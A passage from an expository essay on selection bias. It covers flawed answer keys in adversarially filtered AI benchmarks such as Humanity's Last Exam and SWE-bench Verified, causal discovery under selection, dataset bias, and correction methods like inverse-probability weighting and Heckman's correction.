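Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts, built largely by keeping questions that models failed. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers. The reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

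In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers for each question and letting the question's author reply. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough. From a sample of 300 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public test. They point out that a reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles a question, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so an expert's disagreement doesn't prove that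 an official answer is wrong. But if the lowest of these figures is close to the true share of wrong official answers, someone who knew every correct answer would score only about 85%.

A low error rate among submissions could have produced this. If all 70,000 attempts had been separate questions, the models would have failed on about 19% of them. If 3% of submissions had wrong answer keys, those submissions would then make up about 15% of the failures. These figures are only illustrative, because some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones, and human reviewers rejected many questions afterwards.

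The difficulty of the questions might also explain the disputed answers, even without selection. Phan and colleagues say that their rate is similar to that of other expert-level tests, and that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. To separate the two explanations, we would need the error rate among submissions that the models answered correctly, which Phan and colleagues do not report.

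Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*, a project of the AI developer Alibaba. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The revisions also covered the wording of questions and the worked solutions, so these counts don't show how many answer keys were wrong. But where the original question or answer was wrong, the accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after correction. Many of these questions had apparently entered the test because of their errors and not because they were too hard.

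The size of the gain is less reliable. Zhai and colleagues compared the answer keys with answers from several models and treated strong disagreement as a sign that a key might be wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but this method is better at finding wrong keys that differ from the models' answers than ones that match them, so it favours corrections that raise scores.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

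SWE-bench Verified tests models' programming ability with 500 problems. Each problem describes a bug in an open-source program, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which was not in the problem description. In 26 cases, the tests checked for things outside the description, such as repairs to two other faults. The remaining seven had other flaws.

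OpenAI audited 138 problems on which o3 often failed and found that 82 of them (59.4%) were flawed. The Decoder applied that rate to the whole benchmark, reporting that at least 59.4% of its tasks were flawed. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

The true figure is probably much closer to 16% than to 59%. O3 consistently solved the other 362 problems, and it would rarely have done so if their tests had required a function name that the problem description didn't mention. Those problems could still have other flaws, such as tests that accept an incorrect fix.

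A model can also pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the program. When many answer keys are wrong, a very high score may therefore mean that the model has seen them.

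If someone made a "hard" version of SWE-bench Verified by keeping only the 138 audited problems that models failed on, most of its questions would be flawed, even though three experts had approved every one. OpenAI did not build SWE-bench Verified itself by keeping failures.

### Comparing models on one model's failures

Even when every answer key is correct, keeping questions because one model fails on them can make equally good models look very different. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If a test maker keeps only the 200 questions that A fails on, A scores 0% on them and B scores about 80%. If B instead shares half of A's mistakes, B scores 50%.

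Test makers use two methods to collect examples that models fail on. In *adversarial filtering*, they start with an existing dataset and remove the examples that are easy for a model. SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), two multiple-choice tests of common sense, both used this method, and HellaSwag used stronger models. In *adversarial data collection*, people write new examples while trying to make a model fail. In both methods, the model used to select examples is called the *adversary*.

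In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to filter four datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. For each filtering model, or adversary, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples, removed the examples that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. Filtering with stronger adversaries generally produced lower scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

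The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Some of this was noise, because when all the scores fall between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places. But noise alone would sometimes have raised the adversary's rank on the set it had filtered. Instead, almost every adversary fell, typically by several places, and none rose.

The same thing seems to happen when people write the examples. In the last two rounds of ANLI, an adversarially written dataset for natural language inference, annotators tried to fool RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at about chance on these rounds, while a newly trained copy of RoBERTa scored well below it. Keeping examples because RoBERTa failed on them had created a correlation found only in the dataset, in which RoBERTa's answer is evidence against the correct label. The new copy made many of the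 same mistakes as the original, so it did worse than guessing. Because they had only two such datasets to study, Phang and colleagues do not draw firm conclusions about adversarial writing.

When examples are kept because one model fails on them, that model is at less of a disadvantage if other models make many of the same mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were used to help select the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and they scored 2.7% and 4.1%. Grok 2, which was not used, scored 3.0%. The models of that time evidently failed on many of the same questions.

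Phang and colleagues also found a pattern like the one in the table of wrong keys. Five people had labelled each validation example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the adversary, the less these people had agreed on labels for the examples that remained after filtering. Some of the disputed labels may be wrong, and some of the examples may be ambiguous or easy to misread.

### Training on questions that fooled a model

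Some researchers train models on adversarial examples, hoping to correct the models' weaknesses. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this approach in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned workers to three groups that wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. One group earned a bonus for each question that BERT answered incorrectly, another for each question that a similar model called ELECTRA answered incorrectly, and the third wrote questions without a model.

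Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial tests but usually lowered them on 12 datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions written to fool it.

Kaushik and colleagues also separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded. For each passage, they took the questions that had fooled the model and an equal number chosen at random from all the questions the same group had written, including those that failed. The random questions usually made better training data. When they trained RoBERTa on questions aimed at BERT and tested it on SQuAD, a widely used reading test, it gave exactly the right answer 60.0% of the time after training on the questions that had fooled BERT and 65.4% after training on the random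 ones. Training on ordinary questions gave 66.4%.

Wrong reference answers may explain some of this harm. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and any remaining errors would be more common among the questions that fooled the model. But selection also changed the mix of questions. Each validation set for BERT had 1,130 questions. There were 148 "when" questions in the ordinary set, 103 in the random adversarial set, and 50 in the set of questions that fooled BERT. The first drop comes from what people wrote when they were trying to fool BERT, and the second from keeping only the questions that did. BERT was probably good at answering questions about dates, so a model trained on its failures was trained on few of them.

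### Keeping hard questions without keeping the errors

Test makers have a good reason to keep questions that models fail. When Phan and colleagues built their test, leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. If two models answer nearly every question correctly, most of the questions can't show which is better. A harder test stays informative for longer, and discarding easy questions lets experts spend their time on the rest. Phang and colleagues criticize the approach but consider it viable. In their study, filtering lowered the scores of most models, not just the one used to filter the examples, and on two of the four datasets the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

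Experts can prevent most of the damage from wrong answer keys by checking the keys before the models are tested on the questions. They could instead check only the questions the models fail, which takes less work, but they would then need to run the filter again after correcting the keys. Otherwise, the 40 easy questions with wrong keys in the earlier example would stay in a test that is supposed to be hard.

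An imperfect check for wrong keys becomes less adequate as models improve. If experts find and remove 80% of the wrong keys in the pool of 1,000, ten remain. Keeping only the questions that a model fails then gives a test with about 5% wrong keys if the model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly, and about 50% if it answers 99% of them correctly.

Many of the wrong answer keys are in the questions that models fail, so those questions are a good place to look for them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used 73 multiple-choice questions from existing exams. The study rechecked every question that no model or only one had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys. It used failure to choose which keys to check, not which questions to keep. This method misses any wrong keys that most of the models agree with.

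Measuring the overall error rate requires a random sample of the whole test, like the 300 questions that Phan and colleagues audited. If OpenAI had also audited 100 of the 362 problems that o3 solved, it could have estimated the error rate for all 500. Ideally, auditors would not know which questions the models failed on, since knowing could make them more suspicious of the answer key.

For fairer comparisons, Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary's score to judge how hard a test is. Filtering with several different models might spread the disadvantage more evenly among models, but it would still favour examples with disputed labels. Correcting the answer key doesn't help when people disagree because a question is ambiguous. For such questions, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human answers and scoring models on how well they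 predict the whole range of responses.

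## Can the dataset alone show that selection produced a correlation?

Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues could see that hospital admission had changed an odds ratio because they also had a survey of the community. Someone who downloads a dataset usually has only the selected cases, and very different populations can produce the same selected cases.

### Many populations can give the same dataset

The data show only how common each combination of x and y is among the selected cases:

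P(x,y | S=1) = P(x,y) × s(x,y) / P(S=1)

We can estimate the left side. On the right, we know neither the population nor the selection probabilities, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. For example, the soft filter for web documents left 360 documents that were both well written and linked, 960 that were only well written, 960 that were only linked and 640 that were neither. All of these histories lead to those counts:

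| Population: both, W only, L only, neither | Odds ratio in the population | Share kept, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 1,600, 1,600, 6,400 | 1 | 90%, 60%, 60%, 10% |
| 3,600, 9,600, 9,600, 6,400 | 0.25 | 10% of each |
| 4,000, 2,000, 2,000, 4,000 | 4 | 9%, 48%, 48%, 16% |

In the first row, writing and links are unrelated and the filter creates the correlation. In the second, they are negatively related and the dataset is a random tenth of the documents. In the third, they are positively related and the filter reverses the relationship. Every statistic about W and L in the dataset is the same in all three cases, so neither a better statistical test nor more data would tell them apart.

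With the right filter, any population that contains all four combinations could have produced these counts. The filter would keep each combination at a rate proportional to its count in the dataset divided by its count in the population, scaled so that no rate exceeds 1. Some of these filters would be bizarre, but we can doubt them only because of what we know about filters and documents.

The same problem arises with causal graphs. If X and Y are correlated in a dataset, X may affect Y, Y may affect X, a hidden cause may affect both, or both may affect selection. In *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013) find that the graphs that fit this case have almost nothing in common. The correlation rules out a graph with no arrows, but we can't tell from it which of the four explanations is right. Bareinboim and Pearl write that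 selection bias "can hardly be detected" in experiments or observational studies.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether selection produced a correlation. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Suppose that 10% of all cars have a flat battery and 10% have a broken starter, independently. Of 1,000 cars, 190 won't start: 90 with only a flat battery, 90 with only a broken starter and 10 with both. A mechanic who finds that a car's battery is charged can therefore conclude that its starter is broken.

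Chen and colleagues show how to draw a causal graph for the workshop's cars in which a two-headed arrow can stand for either a hidden common cause or hidden selection. The mechanic can use this graph to predict that charging the battery will start 47% of the cars she sees, although 90% of all cars would start with a charged battery. She can make this prediction without knowing why the two faults are correlated, but she can't tell from the arrow whether they are correlated in cars that never come to her workshop.

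### Patterns among four variables

With more variables, we can also check for *conditional independences*, where two variables are unrelated once we hold others fixed. Some combinations of these are hard to explain without selection.

Suppose four people sit at the north, east, south and west sides of a square table, and each picks a red or blue hat by tossing a coin. A photo editor checks each pair of neighbours. She passes every matching pair, rejects each mismatched pair with probability one half, and publishes the photograph only if all four pairs pass. In the published photographs, neighbours' hats match 68% of the time and opposite hats match 61% of the time, compared with 50% for both before selection.

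Among published photographs with the same east and west hats, the north hat no longer helps predict the south hat. Likewise, the east and west hats are independent given the north and south hats. No other independences hold. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives this pattern as a case where selection must be present, taking the example from *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery* (Zhang, 2008).

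To see why, suppose there is no selection. Each pair of neighbours must then be linked, either because one hat affects the other or because a hidden cause affects both. Every link therefore has at least one arrowhead. But no seat can have arrowheads from both of its neighbours. If arrows from east and west both pointed at north, north would be a collider, and holding it fixed would make east and west dependent, which the pattern rules out. With four links, four seats and at most one arrowhead per seat, the arrows must form a circle around the table. Causal graphs don't allow loops, so the pattern requires selection.

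The *FCI* (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm automates this kind of reasoning. It tests whether each pair of variables is independent given various sets of the others, then works out which arrows are compatible with the results. Zhang proved that, with some additional rules, FCI finds everything about the causal structure that can be learned from dependence and independence among the variables.

FCI allows for hidden common causes, but Spirtes and colleagues set out other assumptions that it needs. The *causal Markov assumption* is that, once we include S and enough hidden variables, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. *Faithfulness* means that every independence in the selected data follows from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. The same causal graph must also hold for selected and unselected cases. This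 would fail if a drug affected only women and the dataset contained only men. As *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) emphasises, the results of the independence tests must also be correct.

These assumptions can fail in ordinary situations. Spirtes and colleagues warn that the Markov assumption generally doesn't hold in populations with feedback. If the four people kept changing hats to match their neighbours, photographs taken at random moments could show the same pattern without an editor. A weak dependence can also look like independence in a finite sample, and one such mistake can change several arrows. *A Logical Characterization of Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2012) reports that researchers often regarded FCI's output as unreliable in practice.

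Under the same assumptions, we can sometimes show that selection did not produce a correlation. Suppose practice and leg length are unrelated in a dataset of runners, but both predict speed. Both also predict prizes, but not among runners of equal speed, and there are no other independences. Spirtes and colleagues show that this pattern implies that speed affects prizes, even if there are hidden causes and selection. It also implies that speed doesn't affect who is in the dataset. If it did, practice and leg length would be dependent in the dataset, because it includes only the runners who were selected.

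The photo editor left a recognisable pattern because each of her checks involved only two hats. If she had judged each photograph as a whole, every hat would generally depend on every other, no matter what we held fixed, and FCI would have no independences to use. Filters that give each document a single quality score often work this way.

### Traces of a total score

Dai and colleagues looked for evidence of selection that remains when there are no conditional independences. In their simplest example, a filter keeps only the cases where a weighted sum of four independent, normally distributed variables falls within a certain range.

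Suppose each variable has a variance of 1, their weights are w₁ to w₄, and the sum has variance V before selection and vV after it. The covariance between any two of the variables in the dataset is then

covariance of Xᵢ and Xⱼ = −(1−v) × wᵢwⱼ / V

With two variables and weights of 1, V is 2 and this becomes (v−1)/2, as we found for documents filtered by total score. With four variables, every covariance is the product of two weights and the same constant. If cᵢⱼ is the covariance of Xᵢ and Xⱼ, it follows that

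c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

In a two-by-two table of the covariances of X₁ and X₂ with X₃ and X₄, one row is therefore a multiple of the other, which means the table has *rank* 1. Four variables correlated in an arbitrary way would usually give a table of rank 2.

A hidden common cause produces the same ranks. If each variable i is wᵢ times a hidden variable L plus independent noise, the covariance of variables i and j is wᵢwⱼ times the variance of L, and the same products are equal. The ranks show that the correlations have a single source, but not whether that source is a common cause or selection.

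The signs of the covariances can help where the ranks do not. If a filter keeps the top 10% by the total of four independent, equally weighted scores, every pair of scores has a correlation of about −0.26. A single hidden cause can't make every pair negatively correlated, because if it moves the first score in the opposite direction to the second and third, it moves those two in the same direction. But negative correlations between all pairs don't prove selection. Dividing a fixed budget between four hobbies can also produce them, since spending more on one leaves less for the others.

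In more complicated structures, ranks alone can reveal selection. Dai and colleagues prove a rule for calculating the ranks after selection. It covers filters with random noise and several filters acting at once, as long as each filter uses a weighted sum and the variables were normally distributed before selection. They then describe two groups of observed variables with hidden causes, where some filters produce combinations of ranks that no graph without selection can produce. They acknowledge that they do not have a complete account of which structures ranks can distinguish.

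They also apply the method to questionnaires, assuming that each question measures one hidden trait, each trait has at least two questions, and traits affect who takes part. The ranks then show which traits are conditionally independent, and FCI can use this information as if someone had measured the traits directly.

In simulations with 5 to 20 hidden traits, this method made fewer errors than three existing ones in every setting, and its advantage grew with the number of traits. But the comparison favoured it, because the researchers specified which measurements belonged to which trait for this method and gave the others only one randomly chosen measurement per trait.

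Dai and colleagues then analysed the World Values Survey, using 259 questions on 13 topics. In Canada, China and Germany, the results suggested that social trust affects who takes part, perhaps because people who trust others are more willing to answer a stranger's questions. In China, a favourable view of science also appeared to affect participation.

This explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because it has no answers from people who refused. The assumptions are also doubtful here. The trust questions belong to a block of 49 that also covers membership of organisations, and a single trait is unlikely to account for all 49. Many answers are chosen from a short list, so they are not normally distributed. The result is a good reason to study people who refused, but it doesn't show how much their absence distorts any particular correlation.

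### Recognising which dataset an image came from

Another approach is to compare datasets. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 image datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. With only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, a classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One dataset had mostly side views of cars, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

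The problem persisted in larger datasets. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a neural network to identify which of three collections a web image came from. The collections held between 12 million and a billion images each, and the network was right for 84.7% of new images. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, where guessing would give 33%.

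The network may have used features that have little to do with what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point out in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the three collections contain images of different sizes, and that resizing them for a network leaves faint traces. They gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels wide. Each classifier assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp, the collection where images of that size are most common.

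Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the real images by content, without giving the algorithm their source collections. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, and they conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content. But grouping sorts images by their most prominent differences, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss smaller but consistent ones. When Liu and He shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which should remove most traces of the original size, their network still identified the correct collection 68.4% of the time. Participants in their study also noticed that many DataComp images had white backgrounds. The collections probably differ in both content and image size.

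If a classifier can tell two datasets apart, at most one of them can be a random sample of a given population, recorded without alteration. But this doesn't show that any link between a feature and a label is false. Suppose two datasets contain the same sorts of kingfisher photographs, but one has many more of them. A classifier could fairly often tell which dataset a photograph came from, even though the odds ratio between a flash of blue and the label "kingfisher" is the same in both.

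Datasets that can't be told apart may still contain misleading correlations. As a control, Liu and He divided one collection at random into three sets, and a network trained to identify which set an image came from did no better than chance on new images. The sets, which they call "truly unbiased", are unbiased only relative to each other. If someone divided the campus survey at random, both halves would contain the same misleading correlation between grades and running.

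Testing a classifier on another dataset comes closer to answering the question, because it involves the labels. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on each of six datasets to find pictures containing cars. The classifiers scored an average of 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Some of what they had learned evidently didn't carry over, but the scores don't show which correlations failed. The scores also depend on how hard each dataset is. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find pictures containing people scored 20.7% on ImageNet but averaged 33.9% on the other five datasets, because it did very well on the two easiest ones.

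### Evidence from outside the dataset

Sometimes we already know enough about the population to rule out a correlation there, as with gender and year of birth in McMilin's study. The z-scores for single words in SNLI rely on a similar but much more doubtful assumption.

Rejected cases are the most direct evidence of whether selection produced a correlation. The soft filter discarded 7,080 of the 10,000 documents. If its designer had saved a random tenth of these, she would have about 4 with both features, 64 that were only well written, 64 that were only linked and 576 with neither. She could multiply these counts by ten and add the documents that passed to estimate the original totals, which would be about 400, 1,600, 1,600 and 6,400. She could then see that the features were unrelated before filtering.

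For a dataset like SNLI, researchers can't save the sentences that workers didn't write, but they can make a second collection using a procedure that differs at the step suspected of creating the correlation. One example is the captions that people labelled but did not write to fit a label. Workers looked at each image for both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so a correlation created at that step could appear in both datasets. LAIONet's makers left that step out. If a correlation appears in only one of two collections from the same population, at least one collection process has probably distorted it, but we need to know how each collection was made to tell which.

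Records of the selection procedure can therefore sometimes show whether selection produced a correlation, without new data. For DeGrave and colleagues' first X-ray dataset, a list of the images' sources was enough to show that hospital lettering could predict COVID-19 for reasons unrelated to disease. If the records also include the selection rates, we can use the odds-ratio rule to calculate how much of a correlation selection created.

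## Can the population's relationship be recovered, or the correlation removed?

If we know the selection rates, we can use the odds-ratio rule to calculate the population's odds ratio. Often we know less, perhaps only which variables affected selection, and want more than the odds ratio, such as P(Y | X). Sometimes we can calculate this without altering the data. Alternatively, we can edit or delete examples until the unwanted correlation disappears.

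### When the selected data are enough

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that we can recover P(Y | X) from the selected data and a causal graph, without outside data, if and only if Y is independent of S given X in the graph. This means that X blocks every path between Y and S.

This condition is sufficient because, when it holds and we already know X, learning that a case entered the dataset gives no further information about Y. The population's P(Y | X) therefore equals P(Y | X, S=1), which we can estimate from the dataset.

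Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary by showing that any graph that fails it allows two populations with the same selected data but different values of P(Y | X). Selection by label is the simplest case. Suppose half of all photographs show a kingfisher, whatever the background, and a collector keeps 90% of those and 30% of the rest. In the dataset, 75% of photographs show a kingfisher. The figure would also be 75% if 60% of all photographs showed one and the collector kept 50% of those and 25% of the rest. No calculation on the dataset can return 50% in the first case and 60% in the second.

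Selecting by the input passes the test, as long as X includes everything about the input that affected selection. Selecting by the label fails it, although the odds ratio survives. Selecting by both fails it too, and usually changes the odds ratio as well. (Selecting by caption passes a similar test for a different quantity, the distribution of images given their captions.)

The test can fail even if neither X nor Y affects selection. Suppose a survey asks pupils about private coaching (X) and grades (Y), but reaches only pupils in the city. Coaching is easier to get in the city and for rich families, who also help with grades in other ways. Coaching is then a collider between living in the city and family wealth. Coached pupils in the city tend to be less rich than coached pupils elsewhere, so their grades don't represent those of coached pupils in general. Recording family wealth and including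 it in X would solve this.

"Not recoverable" here means that no method works for every population that fits the graph. Someone with additional knowledge, for example of the selection rates, may still be able to recover the relationship. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that even the graph is hard to know, but argue that every method of recovery relies on this knowledge, explicitly or implicitly. The selected data rarely reveal the graph, so researchers usually have to base it on what they know about how the data were collected.

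### Adding data about the population

Outside data can help when a third variable, C, accounts for the link between Y and selection. Bareinboim and colleagues give the formula

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S=1) × P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the values of C. The first factor comes from the dataset and the second from the outside data.

Suppose a dataset combines wildlife photographs from an Arctic station and a mountain park. Polar bears appear in 40% of the station's snowy photographs and in none of the park's. If 90% of the dataset's snowy photographs come from the station, 36% of the dataset's snowy photographs show a polar bear. But if only 20% of all the snowy photographs taken at the two places come from the station, according to their own records, the share showing a polar bear in the population is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 8%.

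The formula holds if Y is independent of S given X and C. In this example, that means the collectors must not have favoured bears when choosing among snowy photographs from the same place. The dataset must also record C with X and Y and, for a given x, include examples of every value of C that occurs with that x in the population. If it had no snowy photographs from the park, we couldn't estimate the park's term.

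If no outside source gives P(c | x), we might try to recover it in turn from other variables. Bareinboim and colleagues show that chains of such steps recover only what the formula already covers, though they don't rule out every other approach.

If the collectors selected only by label, it is also enough to know how common each label is in the population, because we can then correct the base rates, as in the kingfisher example.

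Predicting what would happen if we changed X is harder, because we also have to deal with confounding. *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) gives conditions for handling both biases together. Two papers from 2025 develop this work.

*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) starts from experiments instead of observations. In its example, half of all patients with a kind of pneumonia are severely ill. A drug trial recruits 70% of the severely ill and 30% of the mildly ill, so 70% of its participants are severely ill. If the drug cures 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, the cure rate in the trial will be 52%, although the rate among all patients would be 60%. Weighting the two cure rates by the population's shares of severe and mild cases gives the correct 60%.

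To choose variables for this correction, He and colleagues draw a *twin network*. It contains two copies of the causal graph, one for what happened and one for what would have happened under a chosen treatment. The copies share their background causes. The correction works if the chosen variables separate selection in the first copy from the outcome in the second. He and colleagues call their criteria complete, but their main theorems state only when recovery is possible, not when it is impossible.

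*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias and Confounding* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) covers continuous variables. Its example is a bank that wants to know how income affects loan defaults but only sees defaults on loans it has issued. An existing method, *repeated regression*, fits a model to the borrowers that predicts default from income and other records, such as spending. It then applies the model to a sample of people not selected by the bank's decisions and relates the predicted defaults to income. Hafer and Marx add an adjustment for confounding, for instance by using people's jobs to account for unmeasured financial literacy. They show that, without confounding, their estimator varies less from sample to sample than repeated regression. The basic version assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors.

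Regression also produces predictions for people unlike any borrower by extending the fitted line, but those predictions are reliable only if the line holds for those people too.

### Weighting by selection probability

If we know the selection probabilities, we can recover the whole population table, not just the odds ratio. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each count by the probability that such a case entered the dataset. For the soft filter that we applied to 10,000 web documents, this gives:

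| Kind of document | Kept | Selection probability | Kept ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and linked | 360 | 0.9 | 400 |
| Only well written | 960 | 0.6 | 1,600 |
| Only linked | 960 | 0.6 | 1,600 |
| Neither | 640 | 0.1 | 6,400 |

These are the original counts, so writing and links are unrelated again. This is consistent with the theorem. Because both features affected selection, the graph and the selected data were not enough to recover the original relationship, so we also used four selection rates.

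Bareinboim and colleagues remark that researchers often can't get such rates. For instance, it may be impossible to find out how much more willing high earners are to report their salaries. Someone who runs a filter can get the rates more easily by recording what it discards, but her figures must be accurate. If she thought the filter kept 20% of documents with neither feature when it actually kept 10%, she would estimate that there were 3,200 such documents and that the odds ratio was 0.5.

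Weighting also magnifies chance variation, because each surviving document with neither feature counts as ten. In a sample a hundredth of the size, we would expect about six such documents to survive. If only four did, we would estimate 40 in the population instead of 64.

The method does not work for the hard filter, which discarded every document with neither feature. The filter left 400, 1,600, 1,600 and 0 documents, and to restore the last group we would have to divide zero by zero. The dataset would be the same whether the population contained no such documents, 6,400 or a million. The population's odds ratio would be 1 with 6,400 and about 156 with a million.

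Outside data can supply the missing count. If the filter's designer remembers that she started with 10,000 documents, she can subtract the 3,600 that passed the filter and conclude that 6,400 had neither feature. But she can't find out what those documents were about or who wrote them, so she still can't recover any correlation involving their other features.

### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman developed a method that handles missing outcomes by making assumptions about their distribution. His example was women's wages, which researchers can observe only for women who work. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) presents his model as two equations. In one, a woman works if the wage she could earn exceeds the lowest wage she would accept. In the other, her wage depends on her hours, her other characteristics and an error term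 for everything unmeasured. If the unmeasured factors that make women more likely to work also affect their wages, working women are a biased sample.

The correction first estimates how likely women with given characteristics are to work. From this probability, it calculates how far above average the women who do work must be in their unmeasured inclination to work, and adds the result to the wage regression as an extra variable. For example, suppose this inclination is normally distributed. If half the women with the same characteristics work, those who work are the top half of a bell curve and average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. If 90% work, they average only 0.20 above it. The regression can then estimate how much of this difference carries over into wages.

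The figures 0.80 and 0.20 depend on the bell curve, and a different distribution would give a different correction. The method also assumes the relationships are linear. We can't fully check these assumptions because the women who would provide the evidence have no wages.

Hünermund and Bareinboim point out that without such assumptions, the effect of hours on earnings cannot be recovered in this model, because hidden causes link wages to selection. They suggest an alternative for cases where researchers can measure those causes for everyone. Heckman's data included the education, household assets and number of children of women who didn't work. If characteristics like these accounted for the whole link between working and wages, the formula for outside data could replace the bell curve.

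### Weights in heavily trained networks

Weighting can fail in neural networks even when the weights are correct. In *importance weighting*, researchers multiply each example's *loss*, the penalty for predicting it badly, by a weight during training. The weight is the example's probability in the population divided by its probability in the dataset, so it is inversely proportional to the example's probability of being selected.

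In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, giving pictures of one animal up to 256 times the weight of pictures of the other. Early in training, these importance weights strongly affected how many new pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the importance weights.

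Weights matter when a model has to choose which examples to get wrong. A large network can eventually get every training example right, so it doesn't have to choose. It does keep increasing its *margins*, which measure how clearly it gets each example right. With the usual loss, an example with a large margin m and weight w contributes about

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log w, which is only about 5.5 for a weight of 256. This fixed amount matters less as training increases the margins. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse the effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

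Byrd and Lipton considered whether the networks were right to ignore the weights, since a clear picture of a dog shows a dog however rare dogs are, and weights should matter only for ambiguous pictures. They repeated the experiment after giving 5% of the training pictures the wrong label. The weights still had little effect, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the usual loss. They replace it with a polynomial tail, so that a well-classified example with weight w and margin m contributes about w/m^α to the loss, where α is a positive number they choose. Weighting an example is then equivalent to dividing its margin by a fixed factor, which matters just as much when margins are large. In their experiments with neural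 networks, this loss gave up to 9% better test accuracy than the usual loss with weights. However, their theory covers only linear classifiers, and in the case they analyse in detail, the weights that work well are roughly the cube of the standard ones. Knowing the selection probabilities may therefore not be enough to choose the weights.

A simpler remedy is L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights kept some of their effect under it, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same in a small replication. But the size of the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to how the data were selected. Stopping training early, the subject of *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), also helps. Many people already stop early enough. Byrd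 and Lipton note that researchers usually train BERT on a new task for three or four passes through the data, while the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples had a lasting effect on trained networks, but weighting examples did not. When they deleted some of the pictures of one animal, the networks labelled more new pictures as the other animal, and weighting the remaining pictures to compensate did not reverse this.

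### Editing examples

A *local edit* is a small change to an existing example, after which a person labels the new version. Gardner and colleagues conclude that, to remove the link between a word and a label, such edits should change the label about half the time.

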